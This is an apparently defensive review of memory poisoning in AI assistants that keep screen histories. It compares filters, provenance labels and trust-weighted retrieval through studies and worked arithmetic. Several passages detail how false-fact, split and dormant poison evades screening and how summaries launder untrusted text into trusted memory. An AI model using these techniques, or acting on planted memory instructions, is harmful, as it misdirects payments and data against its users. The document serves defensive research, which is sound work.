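The 83.2% recall for indirect injections overstates how well Aegis recognizes them. The first three stages caught 155 of the 250 attacks, all with the stage that looks for passwords and keys, because the attacks contained strings resembling them. The injection rules caught none, and the language model caught 53 of the remaining 95, or 56%. An instruction to send invoices to a new address contains nothing that resembles a password, so 56% is probably the better guide to how Aegis would handle the bookkeeper's first notice. Haiku on its own caught more than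 the full pipeline, so a capable model with a simple question may be a better screen than several layers of rules.

A result in *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) also supports asking a classifier a simple question. The attack described in the paper spreads between agents only if each agent stores an instruction to pass it on. An off-the-shelf classifier, asked a general question about prompt injection for each agent's list of memories, separated the infected lists from the clean ones perfectly. It also flagged legitimate instructions from users until the researchers reworded the question to ask where the instructions came from. The source matters because the same words, such as "Always copy the finance manager on invoices", can be useful if they came from the bookkeeper but alarming if they came from a webpage.

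### Why false statements get through

Karunanidhi then tested false-fact poison on LongMemEval, a benchmark in which the evidence for each question is hidden in about 50 sessions of chat history. For each of 120 questions, a model invented a plausible wrong answer and wrote three short exchanges stating it. In one case, the user had 20 Spotify playlists and the invented answer was 15. None of the exchanges contained an instruction, and nobody refined them to get past the screening or to rank higher in searches.

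Aegis refused none of the 360 exchanges. They made up 1.2% of the stored material, yet accuracy fell from 0.850 to 0.300. A false exchange ranked first in the search results for every question, and the poison filled 20% of the retrieved text. (Karunanidhi also tried ranking memories by the trustworthiness of their source.)

The 1.2% figure could mislead, because the attacker knew the questions and planted three false exchanges for each one. A single false statement about a supplier would not ruin an assistant's answers about everything else. But the question that matters to the bookkeeper is about that supplier, and the poisoning was very effective on questions like that.

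Tests of GhostWriter, the attack by email and calendar invitation, gave similar results. A filter trained to detect prompt injection caught none of the hostile messages. A ChatGPT model prompted to look for injections caught 85% of the messages with direct commands but only 6% of those that stated false facts or made polite requests.

Karunanidhi argues that a better detector of the same kind wouldn't help. "You have 15 playlists" and "You have 20 playlists" have the same form, and nothing in either sentence shows which is true. To reject the false one, a detector would already have to have the correct number, in which case the system wouldn't need the memory.

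The first part of this seems right for any filter that checks only the new text. The second part goes too far, since an earlier memory may contain the answer. In this experiment, the genuine conversations containing the answer were in the same store, so a filter that searched them for the number of playlists could have detected the conflict.

### Could the screen check other sources?

In *MemPoison*, Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested such a check, which assesses whether a new entry is consistent before storing it. In their simplest attacks, a single entry is harmful by itself. One example says that a company's online service has moved to a new address, similar to the bookkeeper's false notice. The check cut the rate at which these attacks corrupted the agent's behaviour from 45.37% to 4.77%. So a check can catch a false statement before storage if it has something to compare the statement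 with.

However, a conflict between two addresses doesn't show which is false, because a genuine notice that a supplier has moved would also contradict the old address. If the software always kept the older address, the assistant would eventually send invoices to an office that had closed, and if it always accepted the newer one, it would store the attacker's false address. A web search might find the supplier's real site, or it might find the page with the false notice. The dependable check is to phone the supplier on a number already on file, as accountants already do to guard against invoice fraud. The software can prompt the bookkeeper to do this, but it shouldn't call the number in the notice.

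Many things an assistant remembers are recorded nowhere else. For example, no database lists which invoice template the bookkeeper prefers, so only she can confirm it.

*Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) proposes checking memories against what actually happened, partly because a digital signature proves only that an authorised component wrote the entry. This helps when the entry concerns the agent's own actions, such as whether it ran a test, but it helps much less with a screen history. The notice really was on the screen, so a record of events would confirm that it was captured, but not that the office had moved.

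Few of the statements in a day's summaries would justify a phone call to verify them, so outside checks are realistic only for a small class of entries where a mistake would do serious harm, such as payment details and contact addresses.

### Rules about what may be remembered

Instead of looking for attacks, a memory system can restrict the kinds of entry it accepts. AM-Sentry, the defence published with GhostWriter, does this with a saving policy that comes in three versions. In the loosest, a language model simply decides whether an entry would be useful. In the middle version, the model gives four scores from 0 to 1, and ordinary code combines them:

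usefulness = 0.6 × future use + 0.4 × reliability

vulnerability = type × (1 − origin)

The software stores the entry if usefulness is above 0.4 and vulnerability is below 0.6. The type score is 1 for an instruction, 0.1 for contact information and 0 for a plain fact. The origin score is 1 for the user's own statements and 0.2 for an untrusted email.

These formulas give opposite results for the bookkeeper's two notices. An instruction from an untrusted source has a vulnerability of 1 × 0.8 = 0.8, and the software rejects it. A new contact address from the same source has a vulnerability of only 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. Its usefulness is at least 0.6, because an assistant that sends invoices needs the supplier's address, so the software stores it. A plain fact has a vulnerability of zero, whatever its source. This scoring probably helps explain why the middle version still let 70% to 84% of the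 milder attacks into memory with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The strictest version starts with a better test, which is whether the entry could change the assistant's behaviour, for example by redirecting messages. This is the first of seven items on a checklist, and a poor score on it is enough to reject the entry. If the entry passes the checklist, a second model checks for signs that the text manipulated the first model. This version let in an average of 15% of the attacks with three of the four models tested, but 77% with the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B. The higher figure matters because a screen history may rely on a small model, as Chronicle could.

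AM-Sentry also has a retrieval screen, which checks stored entries again when a request retrieves them. It drops entries that are irrelevant, contradict trusted information, or make claims it can't verify from an untrusted source. It keeps instructions only if their source is trusted. With this screen and the strictest saving policy together, fewer than 12% of attacks changed the agent's behaviour on the three larger models, and 20% did on Llama. Undefended agents acted on about 60% of attacks.

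This is the best result here against attacks that resemble the bookkeeper's. The defence had little effect on ordinary use, lowering one agent's match with the reference answers by 0.01 to 0.04. But the test covered a simulated working week of 32 emails and calendar events, and the attackers didn't know about the defence. The checklist could also reject a genuine change of address, since that redirects messages too. Holding such entries for the user's approval, as suggested earlier, would avoid this.

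*PerceptFence* sets separate rules for what an assistant may observe, retain and say when it views a shared screen. In one example, the screen shows a support ticket, a secret key and an instruction to reveal the key. The software removes the key and the instruction before the model receives the text. A gate before memory lets through the ticket number but not the key.

The separation is sensible, but the evidence for the memory gate is thin. The software received labels with the artificial test cases that indicated what kind of content to expect, and the gate covers only the current turn, with no lasting memory behind it. In a test with 9,600 disguised secrets and instructions, the whole system neutralised 39.8%, the same share as its text-removal component alone. That component did better on realistic images of developers' screens, where it neutralised 91.8% of the secrets and personal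 details that text recognition could read. On types of screen that the designers hadn't used when writing the rules, it kept only 76.3% of the useful text. It removed one server address all 45 times the address appeared, though a developer might well have been asking about that server.

### Entries that look harmless when stored

A filter that judges each entry separately can also miss an attack split across several entries. Gao and colleagues built 1,227 test cases at three levels and ran them on ten models. At the second level, several plausible entries do harm only in combination. In the bookkeeper's case, one page might mention that the supplier has two accounts offices, another might mention that the newer office pays faster, and a third might give the newer office's address. At the third level, an entry has no effect until the assistant receives a particular request, such as one for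 the month-end report.

The table shows how often the poison changed the agent's behaviour in the intended way.

| Defence | One harmful entry | Several entries combined | Dormant until a matching request |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.37% | 51.73% | 76.72% |
| Consistency check before storage | 4.77% | 22.54% | 27.80% |
| Language model as judge before storage | 12.11% | 22.42% | 19.23% |
| Consistency check, anomaly filter and source ranking together | 3.94% | 11.64% | 14.16% |

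The consistency check cut successful attacks by 89% at the first level, 56% at the second and 64% at the third. Gao and colleagues call this a structural blind spot, because the harm doesn't exist yet when the entry is checked. That is convincing for entries that combine, since a supplier having two offices is unremarkable, but less so for dormant entries. One of their dormant examples is a rule to send a hidden copy of every month-end report to an outside address, which a careful reader would immediately find suspicious. The language model also did slightly better on dormant entries than on combined ones, which suggests that many dormant entries show warning signs before they take effect.

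Poison split into pieces is also harder for the attacker to use. In 38.59% of these cases across the write-time defences, the pieces were stored but the agent never retrieved them all together. When it did retrieve them together, the poison changed its behaviour 83.6% of the time. Poisoning a screen history this way would also require the bookkeeper to see every page and the summariser to keep each piece, so it would be much more trouble than planting a single false notice.

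### What false alarms cost

A filter can prevent poisoning completely by rejecting every entry. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) reports an experiment in which a defence scored 23 candidate entries for trust and rejected all of them, leaving the memory empty.

More moderate screens can block few harmless messages and add little computation. In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) ran four simple defences on harmless conversations. A language model that checked each message before storage blocked 9 of 2,250 (0.4%) and increased the use of tokens, the units of text that models process, by 1.5%. A filter that judged memories at retrieval dropped 2.2% of them, but it withheld at least one memory from 14.9% of questions. An audit of 50 of those drops found that 48 had no justification in the memory's content.

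None of the defences measurably reduced accuracy, though the study was too small to detect a loss of one or two percentage points. Bhowmik suggests that the retrieval filter made more mistakes because it judged short fragments, without the question or the original message. This explanation favours screening text before storage, while the full text is still available.

A screen history has far more to check than a conversation does. Computer History records about 292 events every ten minutes, or about 14,000 in an eight-hour day. If a filter checks each event separately and wrongly flags a fraction f of them, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten minutes is 1 − (1 − f)²⁹². These calculations assume that the pace stays constant, every event contains text to check, errors are independent, and error rates measured on other text apply here.

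| False alarms per event | Source of the rate | False alarms per day | Ten-minute periods affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Aegis, ordinary text | 14 | 25% |
| 0.4% | Bhowmik's language model, conversations | 56 | 69% |
| 3.9% | DeBERTa detector, ordinary text | 546 | Nearly all |

Errors wouldn't be independent. Bhowmik's filter blocked the same three messages in each of three runs, so a wrongly flagged window title would probably set off an alarm every time it appeared, and the alarms would fall into fewer periods than the table shows. The totals would also be lower because many events are just clicks.

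The harm depends on what the software does with a flagged event. At a rate of 0.4%, dropping only the flagged text would lose little. Dropping the whole ten-minute summary would discard about 33 of the day's 48 entries. Asking the bookkeeper to review each alarm would interrupt her seven times an hour, and she would soon approve everything without reading it.

Almost all of those interruptions would be false alarms. By the earlier estimate from the web crawl, she would open a page with a known injection about once every three and a half years. Even at the lowest rate in the table, she would review about 17,000 false alarms in that time. Fraudsters may target her company more than average, but even if she encountered injections a hundred times as often, she would still review about 170 false alarms for each real one.

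Checking the 48 finished summaries instead would produce about one false alarm a week at the 0.4% rate, but by then the summariser may have turned a stranger's instruction into what looks like the bookkeeper's own rule. Checking the text of each page once, before it is summarised, may be a better compromise. At 100 pages a day, that would produce about two false alarms in a five-day week, and the check would still cover the original wording and the web address.

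## What record of origin should a memory made from the screen carry?

Screening can't distinguish the bookkeeper's false notice from a genuine one if both use the same words. But the two notices come from different people, and software can try to record that. A provenance label marks a memory entry with the source of its content and how much trust that source deserves.

Software can usually label the origin of a file or a tool's output by the channel that delivered it. But a screen is a single channel that carries content from many sources. In the bookkeeper's email program, the folder names come from the developer, the draft comes from the bookkeeper, and the messages in the inbox can come from anyone who has her address.

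A label such as "from Thunderbird" would therefore be too coarse. Seip and colleagues labelled 20,744 visible elements by hand on 160 screens. In the email program Thunderbird, someone other than the developer could change 457 of the 906 elements. The share was also about half on GitHub, 42% on Stack Overflow and 5% on the New York Times site.

### Whose words are in this part of the screen?

Seip and colleagues count a region as user-generated if anybody except the site's operator can change what it displays, no matter who typed the text. On a forum, the word "created" above a post belongs to the operator, but the date beside it is user-generated because a person chose when to post. A narrower test would count only regions that could carry a hostile instruction, but those regions differ between sites and are easy to misidentify. For instance, GitHub offers eight fixed emoji for reacting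 to a comment, while GitLab accepts custom ones.

Their method masks the whole screen, then reveals only what a rule marks as trusted. A language model proposes the rules for each type of page from an outline of the accessibility tree, in which software has replaced all the text with its length. The wording on the page can't affect the proposed rules, because the model hasn't read it at this stage. The model then revises the rules using a count of the elements each one covers. It reads the text only in the last step, when it can remove rules but not add them.

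Ordinary code applies the surviving rules to the live screen. It also treats an element as untrusted if it repeats four or more characters of text from an untrusted element, since an attacker might get a site to display their words in a trusted place.

An earlier method, Untrusted Content Masking, reveals everything except regions a model marks as untrusted. The table compares the two methods on 115 web screens. Free text here means text that could express an instruction, unlike a price or a date.

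| Method | Model that proposes the rules | Untrusted free text missed | Trusted elements hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask everything, reveal what is trusted | Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 76.9% |
| Reveal everything, mask what is untrusted | Qwen3.8-27B | 44.1% | 5.2% |
| Mask everything, reveal what is trusted | GPT-5.6 Luna | 0% | 56.3% |
| Reveal everything, mask what is untrusted | GPT-5.6 Luna | 36.7% | 4.7% |

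The earlier method leaves any region the model misses visible. The newer method instead hides most of the trusted material, which is a serious problem for an agent that has to find a button. A screen history could label the text instead of hiding it, so wrongly marking something as untrusted would do less damage. The newer method may therefore suit memory better than the live control it was designed for, although nobody seems to have tried it.

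The 0% result does not rule out rare errors. The 160 screens contained 6,467 untrusted elements with free text, and a method that missed one in 5,000 would still have about a one-in-four chance of making no errors on that many. Elements on the same site also resemble each other, so the test is weaker than one with 6,467 independent elements.

The method would need changes to work for a screen history. The agent in the study visits only sites that its user has approved, so the researchers can trust each site's operator. People browse much more widely. If a fraudster owns the page with the false notice, the method would treat the notice as the operator's own text and trust it. The researchers have a rule for marking a whole self-published page as untrusted, but something still has to recognise such a page. A memory label should therefore record both who can change the region and whether the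 user trusts the site.

By the same definition, the bookkeeper's own comments on a website are user-generated. The method finds them by matching the name beside a post with the user's declared identity. A screen history has better evidence because it records typing as it happens. But a stranger may have written the text she pastes, so the software would also have to keep the label when text is copied and pasted.

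The method can also reveal untrusted elements that match one of 24 patterns, such as prices, dates and reference numbers, because they are too limited to carry an instruction. With Qwen on the web screens, it missed 60.1% of such elements with this exception on and 7.4% with it off. Those misses are reasonable in a defence against instruction poison, but a false payment date or invoice number also matches the patterns, so a memory system should leave the exception off.

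### What happens to the label in a summary

A ten-minute summary combines text from many regions, and the software needs a rule for labeling the result. If the summary takes the lowest trust level of anything that went into it, nearly every entry will be labeled untrusted, and the label can't distinguish the bookkeeper's decisions from a stranger's claims. At 100 pages a day, each of Computer History's 48 entries covers about two pages, plus emails and notifications, and few sites are free of other people's text. In the collection above, only the Python documentation had none.

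If a summary gets a higher trust label than its source warrants, untrusted content comes to look trusted, which is called laundering. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, distinguishes losing the record of a statement's source from giving the statement a stronger role than its source justifies, such as when a page's claim becomes the user's preference. The claim can survive word for word, so checking its wording later won't recover the source information the summary dropped.

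Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, measured how often this happens. They had six small open models write memories of tasks that included hostile outside content, using a prompt that didn't ask for sources. In scenarios based on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks, 95.8% to 100% of the memories were laundered, meaning they presented the outside content as the user's own history, an established workflow or something the user had confirmed. With one model, Qwen2.5-3B, only 8.3% of the attacks led to a harmful action in the next task, but 99.0% of the memories were laundered. A low rate of immediate harm therefore doesn't show that the stored memories are sound.

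These models are old, and the largest has 14 billion parameters, so a current model would probably do better. But a screen history may use a small model to save money. Laundering can also happen without an attacker. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) cites work in which models recorded permissions that nobody had granted, even in ordinary use.

Naming the source in the text of the memory did not stop the attacks. When Xu and colleagues had the models include readable notes about origin, attacks succeeded in 96.7% of the synthetic cases with Qwen2.5-3B and in all of them with Llama 3 8B, compared with 86.7% and 100% without the notes. An entry such as "A page stated that the office has moved" is therefore safer only if the assistant takes the attribution into account, which these models mostly didn't.

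Their solution keeps the label outside the text, in fields that the summarising model can't write to. It also labels each claim separately, and a claim gets no more authority than its least trusted source:

auth(q) ≤ min { auth(o) : o ∈ supp(q) }

Here q is a claim, such as "this supplier's address is X", and supp(q) is the set of observations that support it. The function auth assigns one of six levels, from lowest to highest: unknown, external, trusted tool, user history, confirmed by the user, and system. Only an approval that the software itself has recorded can raise a claim above the limit, and that approval applies only to the same user, target and type of action.

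Labelling claims separately avoids much of the problem with summaries. One ten-minute entry could contain a claim about the bookkeeper's work, labelled as user history, and a claim about the supplier's office, labelled as external. The hard part is finding supp(q), the sources that support a claim. Xu and colleagues use explicit links where these exist and otherwise match exact values, such as addresses and account names. If several sources match, they give the claim the lowest level among them. This should work well for an email address but badly for "the user likes to pay this supplier early", which may not match any one event.

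*Compaction Laundering* (2026) argues that a summariser inherently loses sources because it has to process everything in its input and flattens it into one text, but this happens only if different sources share an input. A screen history could summarise the user's actions and other people's text in separate calls and label each result. This would cost more, and the summaries would miss some connections between the two, such as the user changing a supplier's record because of an email.

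Missing labels and forged labels cause different problems. With 20% of the source records missing, the system that Xu and colleagues built still blocked every attack, but it completed only 81.4% of legitimate actions. When the researchers forged 10% of the user confirmations, 8.8% of attacks got through. Software can therefore assign the lowest level of trust when a label is missing, with some loss of convenience, but it has to protect the record of what the user confirmed.

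### Why origin has to be fixed when the entry is written

Louck (2026) proves in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* that some kinds of label can't withstand laundering, and considers three ways of laundering. The assistant may rewrite the false notice in its own words. A trusted tool may repeat it, as when the bookkeeper's accounting software returns a note that a stranger typed on an invoice. Or the attacker may put the same false address on several pages so that they seem to confirm each other.

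Let D(x) be the authority that a defence gives to a memory x, and let τ be any sequence of these steps. The defence is malleable if, for some x and τ,

D(τ(x)) > D(x)

In other words, the attacker can raise a memory's authority without approval from the user or a trusted source. Louck derives three results:

- Any defence that decides from a memory's content, or from a history that depends on its content, is malleable and allows an unsafe action.
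- Without a record of origin made at the time of writing, an unsafe action is possible.
- A defence is safe if it fixes authority by origin and raises it only when at least two independent trusted sources agree or the user approves the specific action.

These results hold for a small formal model with three memory slots, at most two sessions and a threshold of two trusted sources. A program checked every state the model could reach, 3,270 of them for the third result. To extend that result to longer use, Louck had the program check that no single step could turn a safe state into an unsafe one. The argument that this holds for any number of memories and sessions was done partly by hand.

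The first result follows from how the model treats paraphrasing. Paraphrasing changes both a memory's content and its recorded history, so a defence that relies on either fails. This rules out histories that an attacker can break, such as when a language model guesses afterwards which page a note came from and the software trusts the unclear cases, but still allows a history that software records as each step happens. Louck's own defence needs such a record, because it must give each note the lowest trust level of the material the note came from.

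In experiments across eight models, laundering succeeded 68% of the time against a defence that scored content, which was no better than having no defence. It succeeded 47% of the time against a defence that traced history and never against labels fixed by origin. In a smaller test, a stricter history rule refused all actions with an unclear history, including legitimate ones. It stopped laundering through summaries, but 74% of attacks through trusted tools still worked.

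Origin labels also survived in Mem0, which rewrites memories as it stores them, because Louck kept the labels in a separate record. Keeping labels separate matters for Computer History because its memories are plain text files, and any program that could edit the files could also edit a label inside them.

Louck's main assumption is that software knows the true origin of each item from an authenticated channel, such as a signed response from a tool, and never infers it from content. This is hard to meet on a screen, where everybody's text arrives through the same channel. Applying the rule literally would mark the whole history as untrusted. Labels for regions of the screen could supply finer origins, but a model proposes the rules behind them, and the apps and pages supply the accessibility tree. Such labels would be good evidence of origin, but the proof would no longer guarantee safety.

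The proof also covers only consequential actions, such as payments and messages. If the bookkeeper asks for the supplier's address, the assistant may still give her the false one, along with its source.

A correct record of origin can also mislead. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* notes that a check of origin alone would accept a user's message even if someone had replayed it or left out the messages around it. Suppose the bookkeeper tells the assistant to use a new address and then changes her mind. If the summary keeps only the first message, the label will correctly name her as the source of an instruction she has withdrawn.

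### Records that no language model writes

Laundering through summaries can't happen if no language model writes the record. *Activity Frames* (Iyamu, 2026) describes software that uses fixed rules to turn screen captures into short records. Each record, called a frame, covers one stretch of activity in one app or website. It contains the times, the pages visited, counts of keystrokes and clicks, brief interruptions, and pointers to the raw data. The same captures always produce the same frames, so anyone with the raw data can check them.

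The format keeps inferences in a separate block, where each one needs a confidence level and a link to the measurements behind it. A program can delete the block without affecting the rest. Iyamu's own software makes no inferences. It might record two profile views and a search for people, but not that the user was looking for customers.

These records can be more accurate than a model's summary. On 64 questions about eight days of Iyamu's computer use, Claude Opus 4.5 answered 98.4% correctly from the frames. It answered 80.4% correctly from its own summaries, which covered only seven of the days because the eighth was too long for it to read. With Sonnet 4.5, the figure for summaries was 66.1%, and one summary reported 144 minutes in an app as about seven hours. Both models are more than a year old. Many of the questions were about durations, which the frames record directly, so the gap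 would probably be smaller for other questions.

Frames leave out nearly everything the bookkeeper reads. They contain no text from the body of a page and, by default, no typed text. The false notice would appear only as a visit to a page at a certain time, so the assistant couldn't take an address from it. The assistant also couldn't learn of a genuine change of address from a page's body text. It could still find "the planning document I was working on yesterday" from its title and the time.

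Strangers can still get words into the record. Frames keep details from web addresses, and the software can give the assistant the window titles of email and messaging apps. An email's sender chooses its subject, which often appears in the window title, and a webpage's owner chooses its title and most of its web address. Any of these is long enough to hold a sentence like "Our accounts office has moved."

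Iyamu argues that separating measurements from inferences prevents a poisoned label from passing as fact. This holds for false inferences, but a false window title would be stored as a measurement because it is an accurate record of what the window displayed.

Seip and colleagues treat the browser's address bar as trusted, but their agent starts on a page the user chose and follows only trusted links. People also follow untrusted links, so a screen history should label page titles and web addresses as text written by others.

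The pointers work only while the raw data exists. Iyamu's database grew by about 0.19 GB per active day, which would be roughly 48 GB in a year of 250 working days. Most computers can store that much, so privacy is the better reason to delete the data. The pointers also can't reveal faults in the capture. Malicious capture software could fabricate the raw data, and the text recognition model can misread the screen.

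### Removing a poisoned entry and its copies

Some poison will eventually get through and have to be removed. In *MemSecBench*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) asked agents to repair their own memories after an attack, across 310 cases and 24 combinations of agent, memory system and model. In just 56.1% of the poisoned cases, the agents removed the poison and kept all the good memories they were supposed to keep.

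*memorywire* (2026) reports a test of recovery procedures on a memory containing 30 hostile entries. The score was

recovery = H(poison removed, useful memory kept) × resistance to the poison's return

where H is the harmonic mean, so leaving the memory alone and wiping it both score zero. A procedure based on detecting suspicious content scored 0.036. Records of origin and the ability to restore earlier versions helped much more. But every automatic procedure that didn't simply wipe the memory failed when the poison was part of an otherwise legitimate entry, because deleting the poison would also have deleted a true fact.

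A ten-minute summary combines claims in one file, so a false address can end up alongside an account of the bookkeeper's real work. Storing each claim separately would make the address much easier to remove.

Once someone has identified a memory as faulty, the next task is to find what came from it. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) traces the later claims, actions and memories that depended on the faulty one. Its software keeps anything that also has independent support, quarantines memories that lack it, and reruns only the steps needed to correct the last answer. In 150 test cases, it produced a correct answer 85.3% of the time, compared with 77.3% when a language model selected what to repair. But the failure recurred in 26.6% of cases, compared with 12.1% with the language model, which redid more of the work.

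In the bookkeeper's case, a copy of the false address might survive in the later entry recording that she sent the invoice there. That entry depends on both the false notice and her own request. Wang and colleagues' method keeps a derived memory if it traces back to any trusted source, including a user's request, and doesn't check that the source supports everything in the memory.

The method also needs a record of each step made as it happened, and it can't recall an email that has already been sent. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey from June, found no work that formally defined how a deletion should spread to dependent entries, search indexes, summaries and actions. Wang and colleagues have since covered part of this, but users still have no good way to verify that every copy is gone.

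Finding copies of a memory requires links between memories, and finding the page it came from requires some record of the capture. The raw captures will usually be gone before the supplier asks about a missing invoice, so the bookkeeper can't find out what else the assistant learned from the page unless the memory entry itself names it. If the entry's label contains the web address and the original sentence, she can find and remove every memory that came from that site.

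Poison in retrained weights is harder to remove. A memory entry is text that software can find and delete, but a training example slightly changes many weights that other examples also change, and no single weight contains the false address. With a system like Coco, which can store what it learns in a small set of additional weights, the developer could restore an earlier copy of them, but only if they kept that copy and a list of the memories used in each round of training. Restoring it would also undo everything useful the observer had learned since then. Coco's other option, rewriting a list of instructions in the prompt, is easier to reverse because the software can save each version as text.

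### A minimal label

The label proposed below combines these findings, and nobody appears to have tested it as a whole. Some memory systems already have part of it. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026), for example, records which agent created an entry, the protocol it used, the agent's trust score at the time, and all later changes. In a screen history, one summariser writes every entry, so the first two fields would always be the same and the trust score would be the summariser's. The label also needs to record whose words the summariser was repeating.

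Six fields for each claim should be enough.

| Field | What it records | Value for "the supplier's office has moved" |
|---|---|---|
| Author | The user, a trusted operator, another person, or unknown | Another person |
| Place and time | The app, web address, part of the window and time of capture | The page's web address, main text, Monday morning |
| Original words | The text that the claim is based on | The sentence from the notice |
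| Basis | Seen on screen, typed by the user, inferred by a model, or confirmed by the user | Seen on screen |
| Expiry | When the claim lapses unless someone confirms it | 30 days after capture |
| Links | The captures and entries behind the claim, and any later entries, actions or training rounds that used it | Monday's capture and, later, the email and the entry about it |

Ordinary software should fill in these fields and store them where the summariser can't change them. Karunanidhi's memory system sensibly lets a program give its own entries less trust than the program itself has, but never more. The original words from the screen should stay out of the assistant's normal input, because they may contain an instruction.

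The expiry date is included because summaries can lose time limits. In an example from Chen and colleagues, an agent reads about a temporary payment procedure for a supplier but stores it without the end date, and later pays an invoice into an obsolete account. The 30-day period in the table is arbitrary.

On Monday, the summariser might write that the bookkeeper worked on her accounts, that she opened a page, and that the supplier's office has moved. Each claim gets its own label. If the summariser wrongly links the new address to something she typed, the software can search the captures for that address, find it on the page as well, and label the claim with the less trusted source.

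Suppose the assistant sends the invoice to the false address a week later. The address now appears in an email from the bookkeeper's own account, where it looks like text she wrote. To prevent this laundering, the software has to compare the address with stored claims and carry over the earlier label. An attacker could abuse this to lower the trust level of the supplier's real address by quoting it on a hostile page. The bookkeeper might then have to confirm the real address again, but this wouldn't misdirect an invoice.

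When she discovers the mistake, she can follow the links from the notice to the email and the entry about it. The software should stop the assistant from using the false address but keep the record that the invoice went there, because she will need it to report the fraud.

If the supplier really moves and emails her the new address, that address will also be marked as coming from another person until she confirms it.

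## Should retrieval rank memories by how far their source is trusted?

Software usually retrieves memories by similarity. An embedding model turns each stored entry into a long list of numbers, and texts with related meanings get similar lists. When the bookkeeper asks the assistant to send the supplier's invoice, the software turns her request into a list too and returns the few entries whose lists are closest to it. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is near 1 for texts that mean almost the same thing and near 0 for unrelated ones. As Bhowmik points out, this ranking doesn't take trust into account, so a convincing false entry can rank as high as a genuine one. A provenance label on the false notice makes no difference unless a later step uses it.

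One way to use the label is to give trusted entries a head start. Aegis, the memory system whose screening let through all 360 false exchanges in Karunanidhi's experiment, ranks entries by a weighted sum:

score = similarity weight × similarity + trust weight × trust

Trust is 0 for untrusted content, 0.5 for content from an unknown source, 0.7 for the user's own conversations, and higher for privileged and system content. Aegis also adds terms for age, past usefulness and other details of origin. The calculation below assumes these terms are equal across memories.

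### How big a lead does the poison need?

An untrusted entry overtakes a trusted one when its lead in similarity outweighs its handicap in trust:

similarity weight × similarity lead > trust weight × trust difference

Dividing both sides by the similarity weight gives the lead it needs:

similarity lead > trust weight × trust difference ÷ similarity weight

Aegis shipped with a similarity weight of 0.60 and a trust weight of 0.15. The user's conversations score 0.7 higher on trust than untrusted content, so untrusted content needs a similarity lead of more than 0.15 × 0.7 ÷ 0.60 = 0.175 to outrank them. The poison reused the wording of each question, which gave it a lead of 0.32 over the genuine evidence. The defence therefore had no measurable effect. The system answered 38 of 120 questions correctly with it and 36 without it, a difference easily explained by chance (p = 0.80).

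Karunanidhi then raised the trust weight to 0.35 and lowered the similarity weight to 0.45. The similarity lead the poison needed rose to 0.544, and the poison ranked first for 2% of questions, down from 87% at the shipped weights. Accuracy recovered to 0.4750, though it had been 0.8500 before the poisoning.

The raised setting is seriously flawed because it can rank a trusted entry that has nothing to do with the request above an untrusted one that partly matches it. An untrusted entry loses 0.35 × 0.7 = 0.245 points, while similarity can add at most 0.45. A trusted entry with zero similarity still scores 0.245, which beats an untrusted entry with a similarity of 0.54.

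Karunanidhi predicted from this arithmetic that the setting would shut out useful untrusted material, recorded the prediction, and tested it on two more sets of memories. The first set contained the same poison, and about 19% of its material was harmless but labelled untrusted. The second contained no poison, but the evidence needed to answer each question was labelled untrusted.

| What was untrusted | Accuracy, trust ignored | Accuracy, shipped weights | Accuracy, raised weights |
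|---|---|---|---|
| Only the poison | 0.3000 | 0.3167 | 0.4750 |
| The poison and much more harmless material | 0.3167 | Not tested | 0.7000 |
| The evidence itself, with no poison | 0.8583 | Not tested | 0.0417 |

The defence still worked in the second row, where about 94% of the untrusted material was harmless. This addresses the objection that the label in the first row simply marked the poison. But none of the harmless material contained an answer, so removing it also removed distractions, and 0.7000 is probably the best the method could do.

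In the third row, the raised weights removed the evidence for all 120 questions. The failure was at least visible, since 96.2% of the answers were refusals rather than made-up answers.

The raised weights also seem to have suppressed genuine text more than poison. In the first test, poison still made up 8.8% of the retrieved entries, or about 1.3 of the 15 returned for each question. In the third test, retrieval returned no genuine evidence. This is probably because the poison resembled the question more closely than genuine conversations did.

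Karunanidhi concludes that no trust weight in a sum like this is usable, because any weight that resists a capable attacker will also exclude genuine material from untrusted sources. The argument is plausible, but the experiment covered only two settings. It did not test a trust weight a little under half the similarity weight, which would just have matched the poison's lead. A more careful attacker, though, could probably have gained a bigger lead.

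These results all come from one memory system, with one embedding model and one model answering the questions. Karunanidhi has a commercial stake in that system, but the results don't flatter it. The formula for the lead applies to any system that adds trust to similarity, but whether a given weight excludes every untrusted memory depends on how widely similarities vary in that system's memory.

### Most of a screen history comes from other people

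A screen history probably resembles the third row more than the other two, though nobody has run the test on one. The bookkeeper's computer displays some of her own words, but the dates, requests, prices and addresses she later needs mostly come from other people. Karunanidhi expects losses to grow in proportion to the share of evidence that is untrusted, so 10% untrusted evidence would mean 10% of questions lost. If two thirds of what the bookkeeper asked about came from other people, the raised weights would lose roughly two thirds of the answers.

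She has emailed invoices to her supplier's accounts office many times, so records of her own actions contain the real address. A ranking that preferred those records would push the false notice down, but it would also push down a genuine email from the supplier if the address changed. With a new supplier, the real and false addresses would both come from strangers, so they would be trusted equally, and the entry whose wording was closer to the query would rank higher.

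Ranking by trust would also increase the damage an attacker could do by quoting the supplier's real address on a hostile page. The quotation would lower the real address's trust level, so that address would lose its advantage over the false one.

A stricter filter, such as the AM-Sentry retrieval screen from Torres and colleagues, has the same drawback, because a supplier's genuine change of address is an unverified claim from an untrusted source until someone checks it.

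### Multiplying by trust instead of adding it

If the software multiplies similarity by trust, an irrelevant entry scores close to zero however trusted it is. *MAP-Graph* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses this method for groups of agents that share a memory. Its trust score multiplies several factors, including the reliability of the source and the number of times a model has rewritten the entry. An untrusted or poisoned source anywhere in an entry's history multiplies the trust score by 0.25. If two entries' trust scores would otherwise be equal, the one with the untrusted source needs more than four times the similarity to rank higher. It can outrank an off-topic trusted entry, but even with a perfect similarity of 1 it can't outrank a trusted entry whose similarity is above 0.25, so multiplication can still shut out useful material.

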